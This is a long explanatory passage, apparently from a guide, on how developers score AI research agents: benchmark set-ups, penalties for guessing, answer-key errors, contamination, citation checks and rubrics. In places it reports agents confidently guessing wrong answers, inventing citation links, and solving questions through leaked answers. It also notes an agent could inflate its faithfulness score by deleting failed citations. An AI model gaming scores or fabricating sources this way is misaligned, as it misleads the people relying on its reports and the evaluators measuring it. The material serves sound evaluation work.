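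At this level, small differences between models mean little because the set-up affects scores as much. Steel.dev, a website that collects benchmark results, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model scored 78.6% or 69.0% depending on how the software handled old text when the model's memory filled up. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, tested one model with different search providers and numbers of searches. The best combination in August 2026 scored 89.0%, with a 95% confidence range from 86.2% to 91.3%. That range is several times wider than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 90.4%.

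Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, leaves more room for scores to improve. In OpenAI's comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score with tools, 65.0%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%. But the exam depends less on searching. R&D World reports that Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, so the exam mostly measures knowledge and reasoning the model already has.

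Deep Research Bench, which has grown to 169 tasks, is also far from solved. The highest score on FutureSearch's leaderboard of June 2026 was 0.553, for Claude Opus 4.6. Bosse and colleagues estimated that even a perfect agent would score only about 0.8 on the original 89 tasks, because some answers are subjective, the key may contain errors and language models do part of the grading. The highest achievable score may be different for the larger set, although o3 scored about the same on both.

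The leaderboard doesn't include models released after June, and its agents also do less work. The leading agent spent about $0.53 and three minutes per task, while Anthropic allowed Claude Opus 5 up to 10 million tokens on BrowseComp. Part of the gap between scores on the two benchmarks may therefore come from how much work the agents did rather than how difficult the tasks are.

### How to score "I don't know"

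Under all these rules, an agent that admits it doesn't know scores zero, the same as one that gives a wrong answer. An agent that always guesses will score higher, because a guess might be right. The housing office is worse off with the guessing agent, because an official can look up a missing loan limit but may not notice a wrong one.

A developer can correct this by taking points off for wrong answers. Suppose two agents each answer 100 questions.

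| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without penalty | Score with one point off per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Agent B | 62 | 6 | 32 | 62 | 56 |

Agent A scores 8 points higher than Agent B without the penalty and 16 points lower with it. In general, if the penalty for a wrong answer is *p* points, A scores 70 − 30*p* and B scores 62 − 6*p*. The scores are equal at *p* = 1/3, and B scores higher with any larger penalty.

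The size of the penalty also determines when an agent should answer. An agent that is right with probability *c* gains *c* − *p*(1 − *c*) points on average by answering, which is positive only if *c* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). With a penalty of one point, the agent should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong loan limit would harm the city four times as much as a right one would help it, the penalty should be four points, and the agent should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right.

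Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gives as a share of all the questions it doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines. The firm's November 2026 report, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

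Such differences can outweigh a large difference in knowledge. Suppose a model with Astra's rate answers 60% of the questions correctly. It gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 40%, which is 23.6% of all questions. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it scores 60 minus 23.6, or 36.4 out of 100. A model with Argon's rate would match that score by answering only about 39% of the questions correctly. These accuracy figures are invented, and the rates come from a test of facts, not from long research tasks. A low rate doesn't prove knowledge either, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

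For this reason, developers should report right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" separately. They should also include some questions that have no findable answer, as FutureSearch does. Anthropic explains that testing only one side of a behavior leads developers to overdo that side. If every question has an answer, the test doesn't teach an agent when to stop looking. If too many have none, an agent that gives up early will look good.

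Another approach is to have the agent state how sure it is. BrowseComp requires a confidence estimate with every answer. Graders use these estimates to compute the calibration error, which measures the gap between the stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. In BrowseComp-Plus, with the better search method, the error was about 9% for GPT-5 and 55% for GPT-4.1. An official could reasonably look up the answers to which GPT-5 gave low confidence, but GPT-4.1's estimates would have been a poor guide to which answers to check.

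A refusal is different from "I don't know", because the model may know the answer but decline for safety reasons. How a benchmark scores refusals can also change the ranking. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, that model ranked highest on the questions it answered itself but fell significantly when testers counted refusals as failures. Both results are useful, because the first is closer to what the model can do and the second to what a customer with such questions would get.

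### When the answer key is wrong

All these scores depend on the answer key. If 4% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a perfect agent will score about 96%. An agent that scores 92% appears to miss eight questions in every hundred, but up to four of those may be errors in the key. This share grows as agents improve, so a nearly solved benchmark needs a more accurate key than a difficult one. On BrowseComp, a score of 91.5% leaves about 108 questions on which the agent's answer differs from the key, and only checking each question can show which is wrong.

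BrowseComp-Plus included such a check. GPT-4.1 had all the evidence and still failed 6.5% of the questions, or about 54. People reviewed each one and confirmed that the documents contained the answer, so the errors were the model's. The answers to the other questions in BrowseComp are less certain. Of the 1,005 questions that reached the students, 175 did not pass, most often because the students couldn't find enough evidence with reasonable effort. The keys may still be right, and the scores of late 2026 suggest that most of them are, since agents would rarely arrive at the same wrong answer as the key by themselves.

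A developer who reviews only the disagreements will miss some errors. If the key gives Eastvale's loan limit as €10,000 because its author read the old page, an agent that reads the same page will earn a point for the same wrong answer. An audit should therefore also sample the answers marked correct, and it may lead developers to revise labels that experts supplied.

Other answer keys are right at first but go out of date. The simplest precaution is to put a date in the question, for example by asking for the loan limit on March 1, 2026, although an agent may then have trouble finding the old figure. A frozen store of pages like RetroSearch keeps the evidence consistent with the key, but not indefinitely, because newer models are trained on more recent text and may know about events that happened after FutureSearch saved the pages. Bosse and colleagues expect to rebuild the store and repeat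 the whole evaluation periodically.

Grading can also be too strict even when the answer key is right. Anthropic describes an extreme case from CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research by running its code. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the key was "96.124991…", a difference of only 0.005. Some task descriptions were ambiguous, and other tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and used a less restrictive agent set-up, the score rose to 95%.

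Anthropic doesn't say how much of the increase came from each change. The agent set-up is part of what a benchmark measures, so some of the improvement was probably real. Anthropic, like any developer, had more reason to look for faults that lowered its own model's score than for faults that raised it, so corrected scores are likely to be too high unless somebody checks for both. Still, no set-up could have made "96.12" match the key, and a customer who saw only the 42% would have seriously underestimated the model.

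Grading errors can reward the wrong behavior. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found tasks in its own benchmark that told agents to reach a certain score but whose grader required them to exceed it. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them.

Some checks can find faulty tasks and graders early. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task and running it through the grader to confirm that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts a correct answer. It also suggests that two experts should independently agree on whether an answer passes. If a leading model fails a task on all of many attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than too difficult.

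### When the agent has seen the answers

A benchmark loses its value if agents can get the answers without doing the research. Developers call this contamination. The model may have learned the answers during training, or the agent may come across them online during the test.

To look for the first kind, a developer can ask the questions without letting the agent search, as Chen and colleagues did with BrowseComp-Plus. Claude Opus 4 answered 2.4% correctly from memory and GPT-4.1 3.9%, but o3 answered 19.5% and GPT-5 26.2%. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have trained o3 and GPT-5 on BrowseComp. These models may instead have learned more obscure facts in training, and the results don't show which explanation is correct. Either way, part of GPT-5's score of 70.1% may come from memory rather than research.

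FutureSearch looked for subtler signs of memorized outcomes when it tested Claude Opus 5 on forecasting questions. The model had training data from as late as May 2026 and had to make forecasts as of late April or May, so it might already have known some outcomes. FutureSearch asked it about five events from May 2026, including the winner of the Kentucky Derby, and it got none right. It was also no better on questions close to its training period than on later ones, and made fewer near-certain forecasts than most other models. A model that had memorized the outcomes would probably have shown at least one of these signs, though their absence doesn't prove that it knew nothing.

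Answers can also leak onto the web, where a research agent is likely to find them as it searches. Chen and colleagues cite a study that found 3% of the answers to Humanity's Last Exam on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. A developer can block known pages, but new copies keep appearing.

Leaked answers may have only a small effect on a score. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic reported that an improved check found 11 BrowseComp questions that a team of agents had solved in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran these questions, the agents still got eight right, so the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. However, developers can correct only for the leaks they detect.

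Keeping the questions secret is the surest protection against leaks, so FutureSearch publishes only a sample. But a tester still has to send the questions to the company whose model is being tested. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because the model developer's data rules would have exposed the foundation's private questions. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors in the answer key.

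### What a right short answer leaves open

Even with a perfect answer key and no leaks, a right answer shows only that the agent got one fact right. If the housing office's agent correctly answers that Northport pays €5,000, the developer still knows nothing about the other 24 claims in a typical report, or about whether the report will mention the cost of wiring. The agent may also have reached the right figure through a bad step, such as guessing between two conflicting pages.

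The agent that is best at short answers may not write the best reports. Bosse and colleagues compared commercial products on 66 of their tasks and found that ChatGPT with the o3 model and ordinary web search did better than Deep Research, which OpenAI had trained specifically for research. They suggest that people who prefer Deep Research may want more background on an unfamiliar subject, which a short-answer test doesn't measure. They ran each product only once per task, so the comparison is weak evidence about the products.

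BrowseComp-Plus shows a similar difference in sourcing. With the better search method, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B and Claude Opus 4 each retrieved about half of the evidence pages. The OpenAI model answered more questions correctly (42.9%, compared with 36.1% for Opus 4), but Opus 4 cited more of the evidence pages it had retrieved (72%, compared with 56%), so readers had more of the evidence they would need to check its answers.

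## Do the sources support what the report says?

Readers can use citations to confirm a report without repeating the research, if the cited pages support its claims. In a citation check, the checker splits the report into claims, fetches the page each claim cites, decides whether the page supports the claim, and counts the results. A person can do this by hand, but developers usually have a language model do much of it because one report may contain dozens of claims.

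### Where the method comes from

The method predates research agents. In 2021, researchers at Google proposed a standard called "attributable to identified sources". A statement meets the standard if a reader could fairly put "according to this source" in front of it, even if the source is wrong.

By 2023, search engines were writing whole paragraphs with links, so researchers needed to score more than one statement at a time. They began to measure citation recall, the share of sentences that their sources fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the sentence beside them. If an answer has ten factual sentences and only one link, which fully supports its sentence, the precision is 100% and the recall is 10%. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, describes a 2023 audit of such search engines in which the cited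 sources fully supported only about half of the sentences.

A sentence can also be only partly right, so FActScore, another method from 2023, splits a text into its smallest separate facts and reports the share supported by a chosen source, such as Wikipedia. VeriScore, from 2024, first removes statements that nobody could verify, such as advice. The survey points out that these methods grade only what the text contains and miss what it leaves out. For example, a two-line report with two supported facts would score 100%.

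### Splitting the report into claims

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) of Microsoft warn in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that splitting a sentence into claims badly can invalidate the checks that follow. Suppose the heat-pump report contains the sentence "Millbrook covers 60% of the bill for households earning less than €30,000 a year and 30% for all others." A careless split produces the claim "Millbrook covers 60% of the bill". The city's page contradicts that claim, so the agent loses a point for a correct sentence.

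The score also depends on how finely the model splits the report into claims. If a report has ten claims and two are wrong, its score is 80%. If the model splits each of the eight correct claims in two and leaves the wrong ones whole, the score rises to 16/18, or about 89%, although the report hasn't changed. A developer comparing two agents should therefore split both reports with the same model and the same instructions. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial research tasks, extracts the claims from each answer only once, so that every later stage of the check uses the same list.

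### Opening the page and judging support

A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, so software that only tests links can miss most citation errors. When Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested research agents in *Cited but Not Verified*, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the linked pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts beside them only 39% to 77% of the time.

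The judge, whether a person or a language model, therefore has to compare the claim with the text of the page. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about how agents revise their reports, the judge can decide that the page supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't contain enough evidence. If the report gives Northport's grant as €5,000 and the cited page gives €4,000, the page contradicts the claim. If the link leads to the page on solar panels, the evidence is insufficient. Both citations fail, but the developer would look for a misreading in the first case and a misplaced link in the second.

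Some pages support only part of a claim. Eastvale's page may confirm that the city lends up to €6,000 without interest but not that households have ten years to repay. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) has a separate verdict for partial support. With only two verdicts, the judge has to count partly supported claims as either supported or unsupported, and the developer should decide which before looking at any scores.

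The judge makes mistakes too. *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that even language models trained for this decision reach an F1 score of only about 80% on the AttributionBench benchmark. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of the claims that the cited pages support and accepts 20% of those they don't. In a report with 34 supported and 6 unsupported citations, it will accept 30.6 + 1.2 = 31.8 on average, so the report will score about 80% instead of 85%. A gap of that size could easily reverse the ranking of two agents if the judge is stricter with one agent's writing style than with the other's.

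### Two scores for one report

Suppose the finished heat-pump report has 50 claims, 40 of them with citations. The checker opens the cited pages and finds support for 34 of the 40. The checker then searches elsewhere for evidence on the other 16 claims, and finds it for 3 of the 6 whose cited pages didn't support them and 7 of the 10 without a citation.

| | Claims | Cited page supports the claim | Only other evidence supports it | No support found |
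|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a citation | 40 | 34 | 3 | 3 |
| Without a citation | 10 | – | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 34 | 10 | 6 |

Citation faithfulness is the share of cited claims that the cited source supports:

34 / 40 = 85%.

Claim groundedness is the share of all claims, cited or not, that outside evidence supports:

(34 + 3 + 7) / 50 = 44 / 50 = 88%.

The housing office needs both scores. The six failed citations will waste an official's time, even though three of the claims they are attached to turn out to be right. The six claims without any support could mislead the city, and three of them have no link that might prompt an official to check them.

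An agent can also raise its faithfulness score without improving its report. If it deleted the six failed citations and kept the claims, its faithfulness would be 34/34, or 100%, while its groundedness would stay at 88%.

Measuring groundedness this way takes a lot of work because somebody has to search for the missing evidence. Chen, Li and colleagues describe the measure in similar words, but their formula counts a claim as grounded only if a page cited for it supports it, so uncited claims always count against the agent. The heat-pump report would score 34/50, or 68%, by that formula instead of 88%. Developers should therefore check which formula was used before comparing published groundedness scores.

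Chen, Li and colleagues scored four agents with both measures. These are the results on questions from ResearcherBench, one of the three sets they used:

| Agent | Citation faithfulness | Claim groundedness (cited pages only) |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 82.6% | 51.8% |
| OpenAI o4-mini Deep Research | 80.3% | 41.4% |
| DR Tulu | 79.0% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 75.3% | 64.8% |

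Perplexity's agent ranks last for faithfulness but first for groundedness because it cites sources for a larger share of its claims than the other agents do. With this formula, dividing groundedness by faithfulness gives the share of claims that have a citation, which is 68/85 = 80% for the heat-pump report, about 86% for Perplexity's agent and about 52% for OpenAI's. The agents' shares are rough because their scores are averages over many reports. But an official who received the OpenAI agent's report would have had no link to follow for about half of its claims.

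*AgenticFinBench* uses a two-stage audit to check separately whether a claim has support and whether it is true. The auditor first looks for support in the transcript, including the pages the agent retrieved and any calculation whose inputs appear there. If there is none, the auditor looks for evidence elsewhere and marks the claim as verified, refuted or unverified. Only a refuted claim counts as a hallucination. Between 43% and 91% of the claims that failed the transcript check turned out to be correct, so treating them all as false would have raised many false alarms.

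### Counting good citations

A percentage doesn't show how many useful sources a reader receives. FACT, the half of *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026) that deals with citations, therefore reports two measures. One is citation accuracy, which is similar to citation faithfulness, and the other is the number of effective citations, meaning those whose sources support the claims they are cited for. Experts in 22 fields wrote the benchmark's 100 research tasks.

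The heat-pump report has 34 effective citations and an accuracy of 85%. Another agent might write a longer report with 100 citations, 60 of them good. That report would have more effective citations but an accuracy of only 60%. A specialist gathering material might prefer it, but an official with an hour to spare probably wouldn't, because 40 of its citations are bad and nothing shows which ones.

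FACT scores also depend on the tasks. The Decoder reports that a team at the electronics company Oppo used FACT to test 13 agents on a different benchmark. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research had the best citation accuracy, at just 65.98%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the best score for overall report quality.

### Pages that won't open

Suppose that four of the six failed citations in the heat-pump report failed because the checker couldn't open the page. The other two pages opened but didn't support their claims. If the checker drops the four from the count, faithfulness rises from 34/40 to

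34 / 36 ≈ 94%.

If four of 40 cited pages don't open and 34 of the others support their claims, the score is 94% with the four left out and 85% with them counted as unsupported. Neither figure is obviously right, because the true score could be anywhere from 85%, if none of the four pages supports its claim, to 95%, if they all do. The most informative result is that range, along with the number of pages that didn't open.

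The scoring of a link that fails to open should depend on why it failed. A newspaper may block the checker's software but open normally for a subscriber, and the agent shouldn't lose points for that. In *CompareDR*, Wu and colleagues similarly tell their grader not to lower a score solely because it lacks new verification from the web. A made-up link is a serious fault, however, and should stay in the count. Otherwise, an agent would score better by inventing an address than by citing a real page that doesn't support the claim.

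Research agents invent links often enough to affect scores. *Citation theatre*, an online guide to checking these agents, cites an April 2026 study by Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch in which 5 to 18% of the agents' cited links didn't lead to a page and 3 to 13% were invented. Developers can often tell a dead page from an invented one by looking for an old copy in a web archive, although some real pages were never archived. They can avoid much of the problem by saving each page when the agent opens it, which also guards against later changes to the text.

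### Tracing claims that have no citation

*DeepResearchEval* (2026) notes that most benchmarks check only statements with a citation. But good writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence. If one sentence cites Northport's page for the size of the grant and the next explains who can apply, a reader will assume both come from that page.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) at LG AI Research built a check for such cases into *DEER*, a benchmark of 50 report-writing tasks in 13 fields. A language model sorts the claims into six types, A to F. Type A claims have their own citation. Type B and C claims have none, but their support appears elsewhere in the report. The remaining types cover claims that are purely structural, cannot be verified or have no identifiable source.

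For a sentence without a citation, the model looks for earlier sentences on which its meaning depends, and the sentence inherits their citations. If *C*(*s*) is the set of pages that sentence *s* cites and *R*(*s*) is the set of earlier sentences it depends on, the checker uses

*V*(*s*) = *C*(*s*) ∪ the citations of every sentence in *R*(*s*).

*DEER* illustrates this with three sentences about solar cells. The first gives a laboratory efficiency of more than 45% and cites a source. The second attributes "this improvement" to layers of different materials but cites nothing, so the checker traces it back to the first sentence and tests it against the same source. The third states that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. It cites nothing and doesn't depend on an earlier sentence, so there is no source to check, and the model classifies it as type F.

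If the model could trace six of the heat-pump report's ten uncited claims back to earlier sentences, the checker could test 46 claims instead of 40. But tracing can also introduce errors. If the model links a claim to too many earlier sentences, the checker compares it with many pages, and one may happen to support it even though no reader would have known to look there. *DEER* also tests claims only against pages that the report cites somewhere, so it can't distinguish a true type F claim from a false one.

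*DEER* scores information integrity, which combines factual support with citation quality, out of 10. Models without web search scored between 1.07 and 2.33, which is expected because they have few real pages to cite. Models with search and dedicated research agents scored between 5.10 and 6.97. More surprisingly, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 6.92 with ordinary search and 5.96 as a research agent, so more searching and a longer process evidently don't guarantee better sourcing. Han and colleagues put the cost of the whole evaluation at about $0.50 to $1.00 per report, which is cheap enough to run the check routinely.

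### Sourcing errors behind a steady score

Developers often grade a report as a whole against a rubric, but a high score often doesn't mean that the report is well sourced, according to *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, August 2026). Wu's audit, ClaimProbe, splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence that the agent retrieved. It measures hallucination, misattribution, the condition of the citations (which Wu calls citation hygiene) and necessary-fact recall.

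In the heat-pump report, a loan limit that appears in none of the retrieved pages would be a hallucination. Citing Millbrook's page for the correct limit would be a misattribution. Necessary-fact recall is the share of the essential facts in the evidence that the report includes. It would fall if the agent had read about the wiring cost and left it out.

Wu found that strong research systems could misattribute claims and omit key evidence while their rubric scores remained stable. For example, if a rubric only requires a report to state each city's subsidy, a report that gives the right amounts but links to the wrong sources still fully meets that criterion.

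The grader may also be unable to see the sources. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), one rule covers factual and citation accuracy, but the language model that applies it has no web access, so it can detect only errors that are evident from the text or from common knowledge.

Adding a criterion about sources doesn't solve this problem. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested a grader on medical answers with planted errors. The grader noticed only 1.1% of the fabricated evidence with the original rubric and 90.6% with a criterion that named this error. But it seemed to judge from memory whether a study existed. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in ten answers with real ones, the grader still called the evidence fabricated in eight of them. A grader that can't look up a study can only guess whether it exists. The grader also detected only 2.2% of planted omissions, even with a criterion about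 them.

Wu also built ClaimWriter, which replaces the part of an agent that writes the report. It extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to an outline and drafts each section from those facts, which stay linked to the pages they came from. Wu put it into three existing research systems and changed nothing else. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, necessary-fact recall rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, and overall report quality stayed largely the same.

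Since only the writer had changed, many of the original errors must have arisen during the writing, and a better search engine would not have fixed them. However, Wu designed both the audit and the writer, and a writer that works claim by claim is likely to do well in an audit that counts claims. The reduction factors also don't show how many errors remain, because a cut from 45% to 10% and one from 4.5% to 1% are both reductions by a factor of 4.5.

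### Tests of public products

Journalists have tested the sourcing of public AI products. The best-known early test is Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, from March 2025. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

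The researchers chose only excerpts for which Google listed the original article among its top three results, yet the AI tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. They seldom declined to answer, and the paid versions gave confident but wrong answers more often than the free ones. The tools fabricated some links and gave others that led to copies of the article on different websites. Licensing content to an AI company did not guarantee that its product would cite the publisher accurately.

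The Tow Center tested whether a tool could find the source of a given text. A research agent starts from the source and writes the text, so the test's error rate doesn't apply to its reports. But the test showed that a product with live web search can still give the wrong web address for an article that a simple search would find.

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. In all, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem.

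These are percentages of answers, not claims. One bad claim counts against a whole answer, so they look worse than a faithfulness score for the same text would. Both studies tested 2025 products that gave short answers, and the models behind those products have since improved greatly.

### What a support check can't detect

A report can have a citation faithfulness of 100% and still rest on poor evidence. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) lists outdated, disputed and selectively chosen sources among the problems that a support check misses. For example, the heat-pump report could claim that a heat pump halves a family's heating bill and cite an installer's advertisement that says so. That citation would pass the check, and so would a citation to Eastvale's old loan page for the old limit.

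The checker has to grade the quality of each source as well as whether it supports the claim. *DEER* measures how reliable and how varied a report's references are. *RubricAtlas* has one rule on whether the sources are qualified for the claims they support and another on whether the information was still valid when the research ended. Standards have to depend on the claim, because an installer's page is a good source for that installer's prices but a bad one for average savings.

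An agent may also find a source written to mislead it. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tests this by giving agents fabricated files that contain false conclusions, but letting them look for better evidence online. The grader marks a report down only if it presents a false conclusion as true. A report passes if it quotes the conclusion and rejects it, or warns that the evidence conflicts. If the grader checked only whether the cited sources supported the report, an agent that believed a fabricated file and cited it accurately would get full marks.

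Several citations can make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose three news sites report that Northport's grant cut gas use by 20%, all copying the figure from the city's press release. If the sites had worked independently and each had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Because they share one source, it is still 10%. Counting websites wouldn't reveal this, so the checker has to trace each page's references, or look for identical wording and dates, and then count the press release once.

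Selective reading is harder to detect because every citation may be sound. An audit of Millbrook's scheme might show that administrative costs fell in the first year and rose in the next two. A report that mentions only the first year agrees with the audit but misleads the city. ClaimProbe's necessary-fact recall can expose this omission if the agent retrieved the audit. If the agent never found it, the later costs are missing from the evidence too, and only a wider search or a person who knows the subject will find them.

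A support check can also reject a correct claim. Suppose the report puts the total cost of Northport's grants at €62 million, citing one page for the number of households (12,400) and another for the grant per household (€5,000). The total is correct, but neither page contains it. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* judges each cited source separately, and under that rule neither page would fully support the total. The judge needs to see both pages together and multiply the two figures.

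*HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) is designed for claims of this kind. It represents a good answer as a graph that leads from pieces of evidence to intermediate claims and then to conclusions. The grader checks whether the report cites each piece of evidence, and then whether the intermediate claims follow from the evidence and match the graph. Someone has to build a graph for each task beforehand, so the method is better suited to a benchmark than to checking a new report for the housing office.

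For an ordinary report, the checker can at least treat a comparison as a separate claim. The report may give €62 million for Northport and €9 million for Eastvale, with a good source for each, and conclude that Northport's scheme costs the city far more. But if Northport's total covers four years of grants and Eastvale's covers one year of loans, most of which households will repay, the two figures don't support that conclusion.

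## How does a rubric grade a report that has no single right answer?

After checking the citations, developers still have to grade the report as a whole. A rubric lets them do this without an answer key, because its criteria apply to any good answer. Whether a report recommends Northport's grant or Millbrook's, it should compare what the schemes cost and explain who qualifies.

A grader, usually a language model, checks the report against each criterion separately, and software adds up the verdicts. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the criteria and deciding how much each should count.

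### Writing the criteria

Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with data and tests, published the ResearchRubrics benchmark in November 2025. It has 101 prompts, each with 20 to 43 criteria, for a total of 2,593 criteria. Sharma and colleagues took many ideas for the prompts from user forums and question-and-answer sites, so the subjects range from business planning and history to shopping.

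Three people worked on each prompt. One drafted the prompt and its criteria, a second reviewed them and exchanged comments with the first until they agreed, and a third reviewed the result independently and made final changes. The project took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per prompt. No language model wrote any of the criteria, because people who only review a model's draft may let it shape their judgment of what matters.

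These writers, whom Sharma and colleagues call experts, had strong technical backgrounds and experience in designing tests. They chose subjects they were familiar with, but they weren't specialists in the subject of each prompt. An engineer with a general interest in heating could write most of a rubric for the heat-pump report, but might not know that old houses often need new wiring.

Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5. A weight of +4 or +5 marks something the report needs to be adequate, and −4 or −5 marks an error that makes it harmful or invalid. These criteria are mandatory. Criteria with smaller weights are optional and separate a strong report from an adequate one.

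### From verdicts to a score

The grader decides whether the report satisfies each criterion fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). If *w* is the weight of a criterion and *m* is the verdict, the score is

*S* = Σ *w* × *m* / (sum of the positive weights).

For a negative criterion, a verdict of 1 means that the report contains the error. A very short rubric for the heat-pump report might produce these verdicts:

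| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares what the three schemes cost | +5 | 1 | 5 |
| Explains whether each subsidy covers new wiring | +3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Reports how many households have used each scheme | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tells the city that a household qualifies when it doesn't | −4 | 1 | −4 |

The score is (5 + 1.5 + 0 − 4) / 10 = 0.25. Without the error, it would be 0.65. If the developer gave no credit for partly satisfied criteria, the score would fall from 0.25 to 0.10.

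An error counts for much less in a rubric of normal length. If the positive weights add up to 70, even an error with a weight of −5 lowers the score by only about 7 percentage points, so a report that satisfies every other criterion but recommends a scheme the city can't legally run would score 93%. Sharma and colleagues point out that a report scoring 60% may have dangerous gaps or may be sound but lack polish. A developer can tell these cases apart by reporting the mandatory criteria separately.

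### What the agents of 2025 missed

Sharma and colleagues tested the 2025 versions of three commercial agents. Google's Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7%, OpenAI's agent 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Without credit for partly satisfied criteria, their scores were 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%.

Between 45% and 50% of the failures involved unstated requirements or synthesis, which means connecting information from several sources. Most of the unstated requirements the agents missed were optional, so the agents often covered the basics but left out what a professional would add. Synthesis failures were more serious because they more often involved mandatory criteria.

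Scores also fell as tasks required more steps that depended on one another. An agent might describe three subsidies side by side well, but fail when it has to estimate how many households qualify, use that number to work out what each scheme would cost, and then determine which one the city can afford.

The paper also describes a trade-off between the number of citations and their accuracy. Gemini gave 111 citations at 81% accuracy, and Perplexity gave 31 at 90%. In earlier results from Du and colleagues, which include the same figures, 111 and 31 are the average numbers of citations per report that passed the check. By that count, a Gemini report also contained about 25 failed citations, and a Perplexity report three or four.

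### Stopping an average from hiding a fatal error

A rubric can make a serious error count by giving it a much larger penalty. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, has 100 tasks based on requests from the company's users, with an average of 39 criteria each. No criterion earns more than 20 points. Penalties outside medicine are usually between 10 and 25 points, but the penalty is at least 50 for harmful clinical guidance and can be 500 for a dangerous medical recommendation. A 500-point penalty would cancel almost any points the report earned elsewhere, and the software raises any negative total to zero.

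The other way is to arrange the criteria in a tree. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), which the NeurIPS conference lists as *AgentSearchBench*, has 130 search tasks, such as finding several pieces of furniture that meet given requirements within a budget. Each task has its own tree, with 50 nodes on average. The grader scores only the smallest criteria, each as 0 or 1, and software uses those scores to calculate the ones higher in the tree.

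Developers mark some nodes as critical. If a critical node fails, the node above it scores zero. Otherwise, that node scores the average of the non-critical nodes directly below it, or 1 if there are none.

Suppose the tree for the heat-pump report has one branch for each city, and each branch has three critical criteria: the right amount, the right eligibility rule and a page that supports both. A report that gets everything right except Millbrook's eligibility rule would score 8/9, or 89%, on a flat checklist. In the tree, Northport and Eastvale each score 1 and Millbrook scores 0, so the report gets 67%. If the developer adds "recommends one of the three schemes" as a critical criterion for the whole report, a report that recommends none of them scores zero.

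The strictness is useful because averages can make agents look more dependable than they are. The best agent in the 2025 tests, OpenAI's Deep Research, averaged 54% but completed only 28% of the tasks perfectly. People who tried 30 of the tasks averaged 79% and completed 54% of them perfectly.

Small criteria are also easier to grade. A person checked 720 of the lowest-level verdicts and disagreed with the language model on 35. A developer of the grading software then examined those 35 and concluded that the person had been wrong in 27 and the model in 7. In the remaining case, two sources gave different years. By this count, the model was right 99% of the time. However, nobody re-examined the 685 verdicts on which the person and the model agreed, so the check would have missed any errors they shared.

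A tree works best when a grader can check each criterion against a web page. It is less suitable for judging whether an argument for Northport's grant is convincing. *LiveResearchBench* therefore uses checklists for coverage and presentation, and trees for citations.

### Comparing a report with another report

Writing criteria by hand is slow, so some developers have a language model do it. In RACE, the half of *DeepResearch Bench* that grades report quality, the model first weights comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability by how much each matters for the task. It then writes weighted criteria for each quality.

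In early trials, the language model gave nearly every report a high score when it graded one at a time. Du and colleagues therefore have it grade each report alongside a reference report on the same task, using the same criteria. The final score is

agent's points / (agent's points + reference's points).

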